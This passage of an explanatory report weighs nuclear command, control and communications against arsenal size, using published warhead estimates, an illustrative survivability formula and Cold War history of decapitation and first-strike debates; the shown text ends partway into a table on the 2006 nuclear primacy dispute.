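# Can better nuclear command and control outweigh a larger arsenal, and what would AI change?

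## Nuclear arsenals, command systems and the question of which counts for more

A nuclear arsenal consists of warheads and the missiles, submarines and aircraft that carry them. A warhead is useful only if someone detects an attack, someone with authority decides how to respond, and the order reaches a crew that can still carry it out. The sensors, command posts, procedures and communication links that make this possible are called nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Comparisons between nuclear powers are usually based only on the number of warheads and leave out NC3.

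A state has a numerical advantage if it has more deliverable warheads than its opponent, and a command advantage if it is better at sensing, deciding and communicating. Nuclear strategists have long asked whether a command advantage can make up for having fewer warheads. The question has become relevant again because the treaty that capped the two largest arsenals has lapsed while a third arsenal grows, and because artificial intelligence might improve sensing and decision-making.

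### The three largest arsenals

Governments keep exact warhead numbers secret, so public figures are estimates. The figures below come from *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a running tally by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a research organisation. The tally now describes the start of 2026. The stockpile consists of warheads in military custody and earmarked for use. Deployed warheads are those on missiles or at bases with operational aircraft. The total is the stockpile plus retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

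| | Stockpile | Deployed | Total with retired warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 | 5,420 |
| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 | 5,042 |
| China | 620 | up to 34 | 620 |

More than half of the deployed American warheads are at sea. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (2026), another FAS count, lists about 970 on submarine missiles, 400 on land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), 300 at bomber bases in the United States and roughly 100 bombs in Europe. The American military's figure for Russia is a little higher than the FAS one. Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, spoke of about 4,600 warheads in March 2026, while Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, their chapter for the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, think 4,400 more likely. They also estimate that between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads worldwide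 are on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American.

Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, believe that China, by contrast, stores nearly all its warheads separately from their launchers, though a few may go to sea on submarines or be mounted on missiles during exercises. They can reproduce the Pentagon's figure of just over 600 warheads only by assigning as many as 160 to newly built silos. The arsenal is still growing fast. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, estimates that it had about 290 warheads in 2019, most of them on missiles without the range to reach the American mainland, and counts some 320 ICBM silos built since 2020.

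In its December 2025 report to Congress, the Pentagon put the Chinese stockpile in the "low 600s" at the end of 2024 (Army Times, 2025). It said production had slowed but still expected China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. In 2022 it had also forecast about 1,500 by 2035, but its reports since 2023 have omitted that figure. Kristensen and colleagues suspect that the forecasters simply extended the growth rate of 2019 to 2023. The forecast could turn out right, but the record is poor. In 1984 the US Defense Intelligence Agency projected more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994, yet as late as 2020 the Pentagon put the real number in the low 200s. Even 1,500 would be less than half of today's American stockpile. The ranking is different for launchers, since Kristensen and Korda estimate that China already has more ICBM launchers than either Russia or the United States.

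The New START agreement of 2010 limited Russia and the United States to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia’s Nuclear Weapons*. The FAS figures are higher partly because they include every weapon stored at a bomber base, which the treaty did not count individually. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to keep to its central limits for another year, without verification. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026), President Trump declined and asked for wider talks that would include China, whose strategic arms no treaty has ever limited. Russia then said it would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did.

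The caps now depend on restraint, because no law stops the United States or Russia from loading more of their reserve warheads onto missiles they already have. The United States has about 1,930 warheads in reserve. Russia has about 2,600, of which some 810 are strategic. On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen, declared that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no numerical limits. An analyst interviewed in *Winners and Losers From Trump, Xi and Putin’s Summit* (Cole, 2026) thought that China had avoided committing to a three-way negotiation.

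American officers, too, consider more than the size of an arsenal. In 2021 Thomas Bussiere, then deputy head of Strategic Command, explained why he took China's much smaller force so seriously. He said that "it is not just a stockpile number" and that what matters is what a state has fielded and in what posture.

### Authority, and the means of exercising it

American doctrine distinguishes nuclear command and control (NC2) from NC3. NC2 is the president's authority to direct nuclear operations through established lines of command, while NC3 is the means of exercising that authority, including people and procedures as well as equipment. Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, complains in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that people often conflate the two. A president could keep full authority but lose every working link to the forces, or the links could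 work perfectly while nobody can establish who holds authority after an attack on the capital.

The American system has more than 250 components. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, sort them into early-warning systems, facilities that collect and interpret the warnings, command posts, and the communication links between all of these and the forces. Some command posts are aircraft, so control could survive an attack on the fixed ones. The links range from ordinary phone lines and undersea cables to special satellites. The Pentagon expects to use the system for five jobs: watching the situation, planning, deciding, directing the forces, and keeping them trained and ready.

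The command system must always carry out a launch that the president orders, whatever the damage, and must never allow a launch or detonation without that order. These requirements conflict, because anything that makes launching easier also makes an unauthorized launch or detonation somewhat more likely, while each extra lock somewhat raises the chance that an ordered launch will fail. The military services built the network piece by piece from the 1950s and last upgraded it thoroughly in the 1980s, and Cortino and Murphy report that experts often doubt how much of it would survive a nuclear war. As far as Kristensen and Korda can tell given the secrecy, AI has so far been used there mainly for support work, such as predicting maintenance needs.

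### One warning, minute by minute

Suppose that Russia fires a salvo of ICBMs at American missile silos. The flight takes a little under thirty minutes.

Satellites are the first to detect a launch, using infrared sensors that pick up the heat of the rocket motors within minutes of liftoff. According to new disclosures in the Pentagon's December 2025 report, listed by Erickson (2025), China's newer system detects an ICBM in 90 seconds and issues an alert in three to four minutes.

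The next step is assessment, in which officers have to establish that the signal is real and estimate what it threatens. They want a second kind of sensor that does not fail in the same way as the first, and ground radars provide it once the missiles are in mid-course. The American radars are in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and Britain. Meanwhile, the command centre in the Pentagon connects the president with the defence secretary and the senior military adviser.

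Only the president can decide whether to launch. If the decision is to launch, a command centre sends a coded order, called an Emergency Action Message, to the missile crews, submarines and bombers. The crews check that the order is genuine and carry it out.

If enemy missiles take thirty minutes to arrive, the president might have ten minutes to decide whether to launch. In this example, the alert comes at minute four, and radar confirmation and the gathering of advisers last until minute 12. The missiles must leave their silos by minute 27 to be clear of the explosions, and sending, checking and executing the order takes five minutes, so the president must decide by minute 22. The thirty-minute flight and the four-minute alert are published figures, but the rest of the timeline is only an illustration. A radar report five minutes late would halve the time for the decision, and missiles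 from a submarine close to the coast could take most of it away. Shanahan writes of "mere minutes" in such cases.

This haste is specific to launch on warning, the policy of launching after sensors indicate an attack but before the warheads land. A state that trusts its forces to survive can wait, see what has happened and respond hours or days later.

### How forces survive

In nuclear strategy, a first strike is a nuclear attack made before the opponent has used its own nuclear weapons. A second strike is retaliation with the weapons that survive a first strike. A counterforce attack targets the opponent's nuclear forces rather than its cities. Decapitation is an attack meant to kill the opponent's leaders or cut the links they need to order retaliation. Pre-emption means striking first in the belief that the opponent is about to strike. Crisis stability exists when neither side would gain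 by striking first, even in a severe crisis.

A second strike requires forces that survive the first, and each type survives differently. Silos cannot be hidden, so they rely on thick concrete or on sheer numbers, since an attacker must use at least one warhead on every silo that might hold a missile. If neither is enough, their missiles must be launched before the attack arrives, which makes silos the force most dependent on fast warning. Truck-mounted missiles are easy to destroy once found, so their survival depends on the attacker not knowing where they are, and they may need some notice to leave their garrisons. Submarines are the hardest to find and need no warning, but seawater blocks most radio signals, so they are also the hardest to reach with orders. Shanahan considers mobile launchers and submarines the most survivable forces and fears what would follow if AI made them easy to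 track.

Command can fail even if the weapons survive. A state can guard against decapitation by relying on launch on warning, so that leaders give the order while they still can. It can also use predelegation, which gives lower commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons if the leaders are dead or out of contact. A third option is automated retaliation, in which a system launches, or releases the authority to launch, once set conditions hold, without a fresh decision by national leaders. Decision-support software has a much more limited role. It sorts information, assesses threats or proposes options for the people who decide.

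China's build-up shows how closely arsenal size and command are tied in practice. Zhang reads it as a response to American counterforce weapons and missile defences, which had begun to threaten the survival of a small force. Some officials in Washington see it instead as a bid for parity or coercive power. Under either reading, China is adding warheads and improving its early warning at the same time. By the Pentagon's account, it has loaded more than 100 of its new silos with missiles, and it is building an early-warning system that would let it launch them before an attack lands.

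### What "outweigh" could mean

Disputes about whether command outweighs numbers often go in circles because people have different contests in mind.

In an actual nuclear war, a command advantage would outweigh a larger arsenal if it kept the damage to one's own country well below what the opponent's warhead count would suggest. This would require destroying the opponent's weapons before launch or intercepting them in flight, which strategists call damage limitation. That standard is hard to meet because even a few surviving weapons can do enormous harm. In a 1958 conversation that Zhang quotes, Mao Zedong said that four hydrogen bombs could completely destroy a country like West Germany.

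To deter an attack, the weaker side only has to convince the stronger side that some retaliation would get through, which requires much less than saving itself or winning a war. A few hundred warheads with dependable command might deter an attack as well as several thousand.

In a crisis short of war, each government tries to make the other back down, and the outcome depends on what leaders believe about how a war would go. This favours advantages that the opponent can see. Satellites can photograph silos, but the quality of a command system is largely secret, and a state that proves it can disrupt its opponent's communications also shows the opponent what to repair.

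A command advantage can also serve two purposes. A state can use it to protect its own ability to retaliate, through earlier warning, more robust communication links and command posts that survive an attack. It can also use it to defeat the opponent's retaliation, by finding hidden launchers or cutting communications between leaders and launch crews. Protection may be enough for deterrence, but it does not stop the warheads that the opponent fires, so damage limitation requires the offensive use. Much of the equipment suits both uses, and an opponent that sees a new satellite constellation cannot easily tell which one its owner intends.

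There are three main positions in this debate. The first is that better command and control matters more than a larger arsenal, because a state that can find its opponent's forces or paralyse their command can prevent those forces from being used. The second is that warhead numbers still matter, because a larger arsenal leaves more weapons after an attack and can reach more targets, which is especially important for a state that must deter two opponents at once. The third is that neither advantage is usable once both sides can retaliate after any attack, because no lead in warheads or command would then make a nuclear war worth starting.

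## How warhead numbers and command quality combine in a calculation

A short formula makes warheads and command comparable by converting both into one quantity, the number of warheads that a state can expect to fire back after a first strike:

*R* = *N*(1 − *fk*)*c*

*N* is the number of warheads the state has before the attack. *f* is the chance that the attacker locates a given launcher, and *k* is the chance that the attacker destroys a launcher it has located. The chance of losing a launcher is therefore *fk*, and the chance that it survives is 1 − *fk*. *c* is the chance that launch orders reach the surviving launchers. *R* is the expected retaliation, which is the average over many imagined wars.

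Strategists call such calculations exchange models, and the serious ones are far more elaborate. Leitenberg (1985) surveys more than 40 of them in *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities* and stresses that the ability to destroy an opponent's forces depends on both sides. A moderately accurate missile may have a good chance of destroying a silo built to withstand a pressure of 300 pounds per square inch, but probably not if the owner hardens the silo to 2,000.

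The value of *f* likewise depends on the attacker's sensors and on how well the defender hides, and only current locations are useful. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), a paper on autonomous systems and nuclear stability, notes that an attacker would have to collect and process this information accurately, on a large scale and fast enough to guide a strike. A command advantage can therefore enter the formula through the defender's communications and command posts, which determine *c*, and through the attacker's sensing and data processing, which raise *f*.

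### A smaller force that retaliates harder

Suppose a state with 1,500 warheads faces an attacker who can find nearly all its launchers and has an even chance of cutting its communications. Another state has 300 warheads but hides them well and has reliable communications. These figures are illustrative and do not describe any real country.

| | Larger force | Smaller force |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads before the attack (*N*) | 1,500 | 300 |
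| Chance that the attacker locates a launcher (*f*) | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Chance of destroying it once located (*k*) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Warheads expected to survive | 285 | 219 |
| Chance that orders get through (*c*) | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Expected retaliation (*R*) | about 143 | about 208 |

The smaller force has a fifth as many warheads as the larger one but would, on average, retaliate with more. Each of its warheads has a 69 per cent chance of surviving and receiving an order, against 9.5 per cent for the larger force. This advantage of about 7.3 to 1 more than offsets the larger force's 5 to 1 advantage in numbers.

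Concealment contributes more to this result than communication does. If the smaller force kept its good communication links but the attacker could find 90 per cent of its launchers, it would expect to fire back 54 warheads. If it stayed well hidden but had the larger force's unreliable links, it would expect to fire back about 110, so it needs both advantages to fire back more than the larger force.

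The larger force could match the smaller one's retaliation by adding about 690 warheads, raising *c* from 0.5 to 0.73, or hiding well enough to lower *f* from 0.9 to 0.8. Better communications could at most double the larger force's retaliation, because *c* cannot exceed 1, but a state can always build more warheads.

When the attacker is already very effective, a small rise in *fk* removes a larger share of the survivors. A rise from 0.98 to 0.99 halves their number, while a rise from 0.50 to 0.51 reduces it by only 2 percent. This is one reason equal cuts in two arsenals can have unequal effects. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988), a RAND study, compares the consequences of striking first with those of waiting. It found that the types and posture of the superpowers' forces affected stability more than overall numbers did. Cuts in numbers alone might even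 reduce stability.

### What the average hides

The formula can give an expected retaliation of 143 warheads for very different situations. If orders travel to each launcher by a separate route, and each route has an even chance of failing, the larger force will nearly always fire about half of its surviving warheads, for a total between 120 and 165. If all orders pass through a single link, the same *c* of 0.5 means that the force is equally likely to fire about 285 warheads or none, so the total will never be close to 143.

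The smaller force looks much safer by this standard. Even if it also relies on a single link, it has a 95 per cent chance of firing about 219 warheads and only a 5 per cent chance of firing none.

The gap between 143 and 208 matters less than it seems, because 143 would already be catastrophic. *Stability* (1958), a declassified American paper on safeguards against surprise attack, judged that fewer than 100 successfully delivered Soviet missiles could destroy the United States "beyond hope of recovery". *How To Think about Nuclear Forces and Deterrence in the 21st Century* (2011), a report by the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington research institute, gives a more formal threshold, set by Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary for most of the 1960s. He defined unacceptable damage to the Soviet Union as killing 20 to 25 per cent of its population and destroying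 half of its industrial capacity. Whether 143 warheads could do that depends on their explosive power and on how concentrated the targets are, but a government would still consider somewhat less damage a very bad outcome.

For deterrence, the chance of no retaliation at all is therefore more important than the average size of the retaliation. Even in this case the larger force still has some deterrent value, since few leaders would start a war with a 50% chance of receiving 285 warheads in return.

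### The attacker's problem

An attacker who wants to escape retaliation by destroying the opponent's forces has to destroy every launcher. If each launcher's fate is independent of the others, the chance of destroying them all is *fk*, the chance of destroying one, raised to the power of the number of launchers. Against 100 launchers, this is (*fk*)^100, which is about 37 per cent if *fk* is 0.99 but only 0.6 per cent if it is 0.95.

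| Chance of destroying each launcher (*fk*) | No survivors out of 20 | No survivors out of 100 | No survivors out of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 12% | 0.003% | practically nil |
| 0.95 | 36% | 0.6% | practically nil |
| 0.99 | 82% | 37% | 5% |
| 0.999 | 98% | 90% | 74% |

To be 90 per cent confident of destroying all 100 launchers, the attacker needs a success rate of about 99.9 per cent against each. The task gets harder with more launchers, not with more warheads on each, because a submarine with dozens of warheads is still one target.

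Lieber and Press (2016), in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict*, explain the stalemate of the later Cold War in much the same way. An attacker had so many targets, and such limited guidance systems, that many weapons were virtually certain to survive. They argue that better accuracy, better sensors and smaller arsenals have since changed the result. In 2006 they applied the Cold War models to a hypothetical American first strike on Russia, and the results suggested that the strike could destroy the entire Russian arsenal. Destroying every weapon requires an extremely high success rate against each target. Against 300 independent launchers, even a 99.9 per cent success rate leaves about one chance in four that at least one survives. How far new sensors have raised *f* is disputed, though Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, think that these sensors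 are making arsenals much harder to hide.

*A Stable Nuclear Future?* suggests that even a low probability of one of the defender's weapons surviving and being used could be enough to deter an attack. China long relied on something similar, which Wu (2013), in *Certainty of Uncertainty*, calls "first strike uncertainty". It means denying the opponent confidence that a disarming strike would completely succeed. Wu adds that the uncertainty has to be high enough, and the Soviet nuclear threat against China in 1969 suggests that it was not at that time.

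In *Living with Uncertainty*, Wu (2020) later used a simplified exchange model to test China's ability to retaliate against the Soviet Union in 1984 and against the United States in 2000 and 2010. He found that retaliation was "far from assured" in all three years, and concluded that China sets a very low standard for effective deterrence. An American planner who required a guaranteed number of surviving warheads would have judged the same force inadequate.

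### When one failure affects every launcher

These odds hold only if each launcher survives or is destroyed independently of the others. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the attacker has secretly found a way to locate mobile launchers and can destroy each with 99.9 per cent probability. Otherwise, it has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each one. Each launcher's average chance of being destroyed is then 91 per cent. If the 100 launchers' fates were independent, the chance that none survived would be less than one in 10,000. In this example it is about one in eleven, because a single breakthrough exposes all the launchers at once.

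Shared failures can hurt the attacker too, because an error common to all its guidance systems would spare many targets at once. Leitenberg also points out that nobody knows how reliable or accurate missiles would be in a massive simultaneous launch, since no state has ever carried one out.

A shared command link is an especially serious common failure. If every launcher waits for an order that must come over the same link, there are two ways for retaliation to fail completely. The link may break, or it may hold while no launcher survives. With *n* launchers, the chance of no retaliation is:

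(1 − *c*) + *c*(*fk*)^*n*

With 100 launchers, an *fk* of 0.95 and a *c* of 0.5, this comes to 50.3 per cent. Ten times as many launchers would reduce it only to 50 per cent, because extra launchers don't help against a failure that stops all of them from firing. Raising *c* to 0.95 with the original 100 launchers would reduce it to 5.6 per cent.

This makes command an attractive target. An attacker that would need hundreds of warheads to destroy a large force of silos might hope to paralyse it by striking a few command facilities. Leitenberg writes that an attack on command could be "of very much smaller magnitude" and yet might entirely undercut a nation's ability to use its forces against those of the attacker. Hermann, writing in the late 1980s about Soviet-American crisis stability, describes a growing recognition earlier in that decade that a small nuclear attack, or even sabotage or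 jamming, could disrupt command systems. Cortino and Murphy report doubts about today's American network, and those doubts also apply to *c*.

The link can be a person as well as a piece of equipment. *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* (2026), a study of nuclear weapons that travel part of the way around the Earth in orbit before descending, considers their use against American leaders. Only the president or a successor can authorize retaliation, so killing the president and every successor would prevent it. But the attacker could not rule out that the United States had already moved a successor to a secure place. It would also be unsure how well its own weapons would work, and the United States would detect any flight tests meant to find out.

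According to the study, these uncertainties would probably deter a decapitation attempt in most cases. The exception is a crisis so severe that the attacker already thinks an American nuclear strike is likely. It might then attempt decapitation despite poor odds, because it would expect a disaster even if it held back.

A defender can make a common failure less likely by adding links that fail independently. Using three such routes instead of one, each with an even chance of working, would raise *c* from 0.5 to 0.875. The benefit shrinks if the routes share a power supply, a relay station or a software flaw. Predelegation adds similar redundancy to launch authority, but it also lets more people start a nuclear war.

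### Draw-down curves and "bean counts"

The formula gives a single result for a single attack. Analysts use a draw-down curve to see how losses grow with the size of the attack. The curve plots the defender's surviving warheads against the number of warheads the attacker uses.

An imaginary force of 1,000 warheads has 400 at ten bomber bases and submarine ports, 300 in silos with one warhead each, and 300 on submarines at sea. The attacker sends two warheads to each target. Each warhead has an 80 per cent chance of destroying its target, so the pair has a 96 per cent chance if they fail independently.

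| Attacking warheads used | Targets | Defender's warheads left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1,000 |
| 20 | bases and ports | about 616 |
| 620 | bases, ports and silos | about 328 |
| more than 620 | nothing left that the attacker can find | about 328 |

The curve falls steeply while the attacker strikes bases and ports, where it destroys about 19 warheads for each one it uses. It falls more slowly when the attacker turns to the silos, where it uses about two warheads for each one it destroys. Once the attacker runs out of targets it can locate, more warheads achieve nothing and the curve levels off. The defender could raise the curve without building new warheads by sending more submarines to sea in a crisis.

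In the late 1980s Glenn Kent and David Thaler of RAND drew such curves for the American and Soviet forces. According to CSBA's *Assessing Nuclear Competitions in the 21st Century* (2010), which reproduces them, either side would still have had more than 3,000 weapons after the other's largest possible counterforce strike. Each had well over 10,000 deployed strategic warheads at the peak. Both therefore had enough to make a disarming strike hopeless, at least if their command systems kept working. But Hermann found command systems alarmingly vulnerable in those years.

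CSBA considers draw-down curves far better than warhead counts, which it calls "bean counts" and "very crude measures". Counts give little idea of how ready the forces are, how long they can keep operating or how they would perform in different kinds of war. Cold War totals also assumed that a country could arm all its bombers, bring every missile into service and send every missile submarine to sea at the same time, which was unlikely.

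The report's history of the bomber forces shows that warhead totals can be misleading. From 1957 the United States kept a third of its strategic bombers ready to take off within 15 minutes. Soviet bomber units never did this. According to Andrew Marshall, an analyst at RAND, they needed six to eight hours to load their planes, which made the bombers "just sitting ducks". Soviet leaders worried that crews with nuclear weapons on board might turn against them, and preferred missiles under the tight control of the General Staff. This concern about command left many Soviet warheads close to useless in a surprise attack, though they were still included in the totals.

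Which side strikes first can matter as much as which side has more warheads. Leitenberg describes an asymmetry in the early 1980s. The Soviet Union had a larger share of its warheads on land-based missiles than the United States did, so an American first strike would have threatened a larger part of its force. But those missiles also gave it enough accurate warheads to aim two at every American silo, while the United States did not have enough to do the same in return. The same arsenals could therefore look like a Soviet weakness if the United States struck first, or a Soviet strength if the Soviet Union did. Even static measures that account for accuracy and explosive power assume that the targets stay where they are and that the opponent does not act first.

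CSBA also criticizes exchange models. American analysts usually started them with an all-out Soviet surprise attack, while Soviet planners assumed that the West would start the war. This focus on worst cases led analysts to neglect more plausible ones, including crises like the one over Cuba in 1962. In its 2011 report, CSBA likens the result to a weight-lifting contest, in which analysts compared how many weapons each side could launch at the other. The 2010 report also argues that there are now several nuclear rivalries, such as US-China and India-Pakistan, and that each needs its own measures and scenarios.

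That is also a fair objection to the formula here, which starts with a first strike and leaves out how the war began. But warhead numbers are still relevant, because every draw-down curve starts from a warhead count. The performance estimates that make the curve more realistic are also much less certain than the count. Leitenberg found "enormous variability" in published assessments of how well a counterforce attack would work.

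### What the formula leaves out

Launch on warning can reverse the result. Suppose each state has a one-in-three chance of detecting the attack and launching its whole force before the incoming warheads land, while its communications are still intact. The larger force's expected retaliation then rises from 143 to about 595 warheads, while the smaller force's rises only from 208 to about 239. A large force that is easy to find and badly connected therefore gains most from firing early. The formula leaves out the risk that a state launching on warning starts a nuclear war over a false alarm.

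Missile defence can also favour the larger force. Suppose each force sends all its orders over one link and the attacker can intercept 100 warheads. Expected retaliation falls to about 93 warheads for the larger force and 113 for the smaller one. If the attacker can intercept 150, expected retaliation is slightly higher for the larger force, because more of its warheads get past the defence when its orders get through. Defences also make a first strike more tempting, since even a modest one might stop most of the warheads that survive a successful attack. Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, concluded that nationwide defences on either side would generally erode stability between the superpowers.

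*R* also excludes the people killed by the first strike. *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a Cold War study, cites estimates that a Soviet attack on American nuclear forces and other military targets would have killed between 14 and 27 per cent of the population if people had not evacuated. After losses on that scale, a government might not treat the attack as limited, even if the attacker had deliberately spared its cities. Lieber and Press argue that accurate modern weapons would allow some counterforce strikes with virtually no radioactive fallout. If so, older estimates may be too high for such strikes today, though not for attacks that use less accurate weapons or a great many weapons.

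The formula also assumes that surviving leaders would choose to retaliate. Paul Nitze, an American strategist and official, argued that an American president might hold back if a Soviet strike destroyed most American land-based missiles using only a small part of the Soviet force, because the Soviet Union could still destroy American cities. His critics, as Leitenberg recounts, replied that no Soviet leader could count on such restraint. A better estimate of *f*, *k* or *c* would not have resolved that dispute. Nitze's side still influenced policy. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) describes the supposed vulnerability of American silos as an important reason the United States sought land-based missiles that could survive an attack and strike Soviet silos in return.

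Leaders have to act on their beliefs about the inputs, and the two sides' beliefs may differ. Wu, in *Certainty of Uncertainty*, finds that the United States and the Soviet Union began to credit China with some ability to retaliate in the mid-1970s, after it deployed a new intermediate-range missile, but Chinese leaders were not confident of that ability until about a decade later. In 1962, a large advantage did little to reassure the United States. Wieninger (2025), in *China's Nuclear Rise*, estimates that it had about 3,000 warheads against 30 that the Soviet Union could have fired back, but still considers that nuclear war was not a feasible option for either side.

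Governments do not always accept what the calculations imply, either. Milne (2017), in *Hope Springs Eternal*, used archives to study how American and Soviet officials thought about their vulnerability to each other. By the early to mid-1960s, both sides had forces that could sustain a lasting stalemate, but neither government ever settled on the view that it would last, and both kept looking for ways to escape it. In Milne's own calculations for the United States and China, made before most of China's recent build-up, each could do extraordinary damage to the other, though the United States might still have been able to reduce the harm to itself under certain conditions. The experts and former officials she interviewed in both countries mostly accepted that they were mutually vulnerable but were unsure how long this would continue.

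## The view that the better command system decides

The case for command over numbers is that a large arsenal depends on few people and installations, so an attacker who could never destroy all the weapons might still prevent their use. John Steinbruner, an American political scientist, made this argument in his 1981 article *Nuclear Decapitation*. Edelman (2026), in *The Three-Body Problem*, quotes his judgement that "command vulnerability is the most significant problem of modern strategic forces". Steinbruner also thought decapitation was probably the only imaginable way to win a nuclear war decisively.

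*Strategic Command and Control* (Blair, 1985) extended the argument into a criticism of American strategists' priorities. For 25 years they had tried to make weapons more powerful, more accurate and better protected, and had compared how well each side's forces would survive, but had paid too little attention to the system that would detect an attack and coordinate the response. Blair concluded that after a surprise attack this system might be unable to reach the decision-makers, or the units that had to carry out their decisions. The United States could then not retaliate effectively, which would give the Soviet Union a reason to strike first. In terms of the formula, strategists had studied *N*, *f* and *k* closely but had largely taken *c* for granted.

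Edelman, who was the Pentagon's policy chief from 2005 to 2009, applies the argument to the United States, which now has to deter Russia and China together. He calls a decapitating attack "the only plausible theory of victory in nuclear war". He points to Russian and Chinese tests of anti-satellite weapons, to reports that Russia might put a nuclear weapon in orbit, and to the orbital delivery system that China appears to have tested in 2021. Any of these weapons might help to blind or decapitate the American command system, though Edelman accepts that this evidence does not prove an intention to attack.

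Edelman is only ranking the possible routes to victory. He puts decapitation first because destroying every weapon in a large arsenal looks even less feasible. Decapitation could still be a very bad option, and he describes such an attack as a low-probability event that deserves attention because the consequences would be so severe.

### How many warheads would it take?

In early 1961, the Pentagon's Weapons Systems Evaluation Group briefed Robert McNamara, the new defence secretary. The group calculated that 35 Soviet ICBMs aimed at 14 installations would have at least a 90 per cent chance of destroying the entire top political and military command of the American nuclear forces. A single event could kill the president, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and nearly everyone in the line of succession.

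The small number of targets explains most of this result. If each site's fate is independent, an attacker that has to destroy all 14 needs a little over a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one to have a 90 per cent chance of complete success. It needed 99.9 per cent against each of the 100 launchers in the earlier example. The standard is still high, but the attacker can assign two or three missiles to every site without using much of its arsenal.

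Blair's book has also become associated with a figure of about 250 warheads, but that figure comes from a reviewer. Grier, who discussed the book together with another one in *Strategic command and control, redefining the nuclear threat*, wrote that "perhaps as few as 250" Soviet warheads might effectively destroy American nuclear command and control. This is best read as a journalist's summary of a debate, not as Blair's own calculation. If the figure is roughly right, the attack would have needed less than 2.5 per cent of the strategic warheads the Soviet Union deployed at its peak in the late 1980s.

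The earlier figure of 35 missiles is for killing the people at the top, while the later figure of 250 warheads is for wrecking the whole system, so the increase doesn't show how much the American system improved. Neither figure gives the probability that the United States would fire nothing in return, which is what an attacker would most want to know.

Blair later wrote a more detailed report for the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress. *Panic at the Pentagon*, a 1986 Los Angeles Times editorial, said that the Pentagon classified the report so highly that Blair was no longer allowed to read it, and that officials burned the copies. The editorial inferred that the report's conclusions must have been appalling. The Pentagon's reaction suggests that officials took the problem seriously, but it also removed the best estimates from public debate.

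### A system that nobody owned

For most of the Cold War, American leaders neglected NC3 almost as much as the people who counted warheads did. Edelman's history of the period is largely a series of discoveries of weaknesses in the system. In 1955 the first full test of the command and communications system exposed serious delays in contacting senior officials. Six years later McNamara told President Kennedy that the system was "highly vulnerable in almost every link". A Defense Nuclear Agency study in the 1970s found that a massive Soviet attack would destroy most of the fixed command centres and hamper the airborne ones.

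Some of the failures were more mundane. In February 1977 Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, ordered a test of the plan to evacuate the president from Washington. The helicopter arrived late, and the organisers could not find most of the other officials who were supposed to leave. In an exercise later that year the defence secretary could not get all the senior commanders onto a secure call, because several didn't reach their secure telephones in time. When Carter joined one of these exercises, he was shocked to learn that no president had done so before.

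Edelman blames the way Washington paid for the system. The money came out of the budgets of the military services, which preferred to buy aircraft, ships and missiles. No part of the bureaucracy was responsible for NC3 as a whole. Leaders took an interest when a new threat appeared, such as the first Soviet ICBMs or, later, more accurate missiles with several warheads each, but lost interest as the fear faded. William Odom, a military aide to Brzezinski who pushed through many of the repairs, called the record a "travesty of neglect".

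This history supports Blair's complaint that comparisons of forces had left out something important, but it gives less support to the claim that command decides the outcome. Between 1976 and 1978 the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which compared American and Soviet military strength, concluded that the Soviet Union had the more robust and enduring command system at all levels. The Soviet arsenal was by then at least as large as the American one. If a better command system were decisive, the Soviet Union should have had a decisive advantage in those years, yet its leaders never tried to use it. They may not have known how weak the American system was, or may not have trusted what they knew. They may also not have wanted a nuclear war on any terms.

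### Soviet bombers and the fear of losing control

The Soviet bomber force of the 1950s and early 1960s is one historical test of this view. CSBA recounts that the force took hours to load its weapons because Soviet leaders did not trust armed crews. Podvig (2025), who studies Soviet and Russian nuclear forces, finds no indication that Soviet bombers ever flew a patrol with nuclear weapons on board. The United States, by contrast, kept 66 nuclear-armed B-52s in the air around the clock at the height of the Cuban missile crisis.

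The early missiles had a similar weakness. Soviet leaders were slow to join warheads to their missiles, and even after the Cuban crisis Andrew Marshall and his RAND colleague Joseph Loftus concluded that the Soviet ICBM force "had not been designed for quick reaction".

Still, the example doesn't isolate the effect of command, because the United States was also far ahead in numbers at the time. The weakness also came from a Soviet choice that the Soviet Union could reverse without building more warheads. In the second half of the 1960s, it began to put ICBMs in silos, where they could stay at high readiness under the control of the General Staff. After that, an opponent could no longer count on hours of delay.

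### Could the United States have disarmed Russia in 2006?

Post-Soviet Russia is a better test because it was the only country whose arsenal still rivalled the American one in size. Lieber and Press (2006), in *The End of MAD?*, argued that the United States was nonetheless close to "nuclear primacy", the ability to destroy an opponent's long-range nuclear forces with a first strike. American weapons had steadily improved, while the Russian force had decayed. Pavel Podvig responded to a shorter version, published in *Foreign Affairs*, in *Speaking of nuclear primacy* (2006). He thought the argument looked convincing at first but rested partly on factual errors and unsupported statements.

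Lieber and Press gave a strike a reasonable chance of success only if it was a surprise attack in peacetime. They expected a strike on a Russian force already on alert to fail. In *The Fallacy of Nuclear Primacy*, Blair and Chen (2006) examined the model's assumptions and accepted only one as reasonable.

| What Lieber and Press assumed | How Blair and Chen replied |
|---|---|
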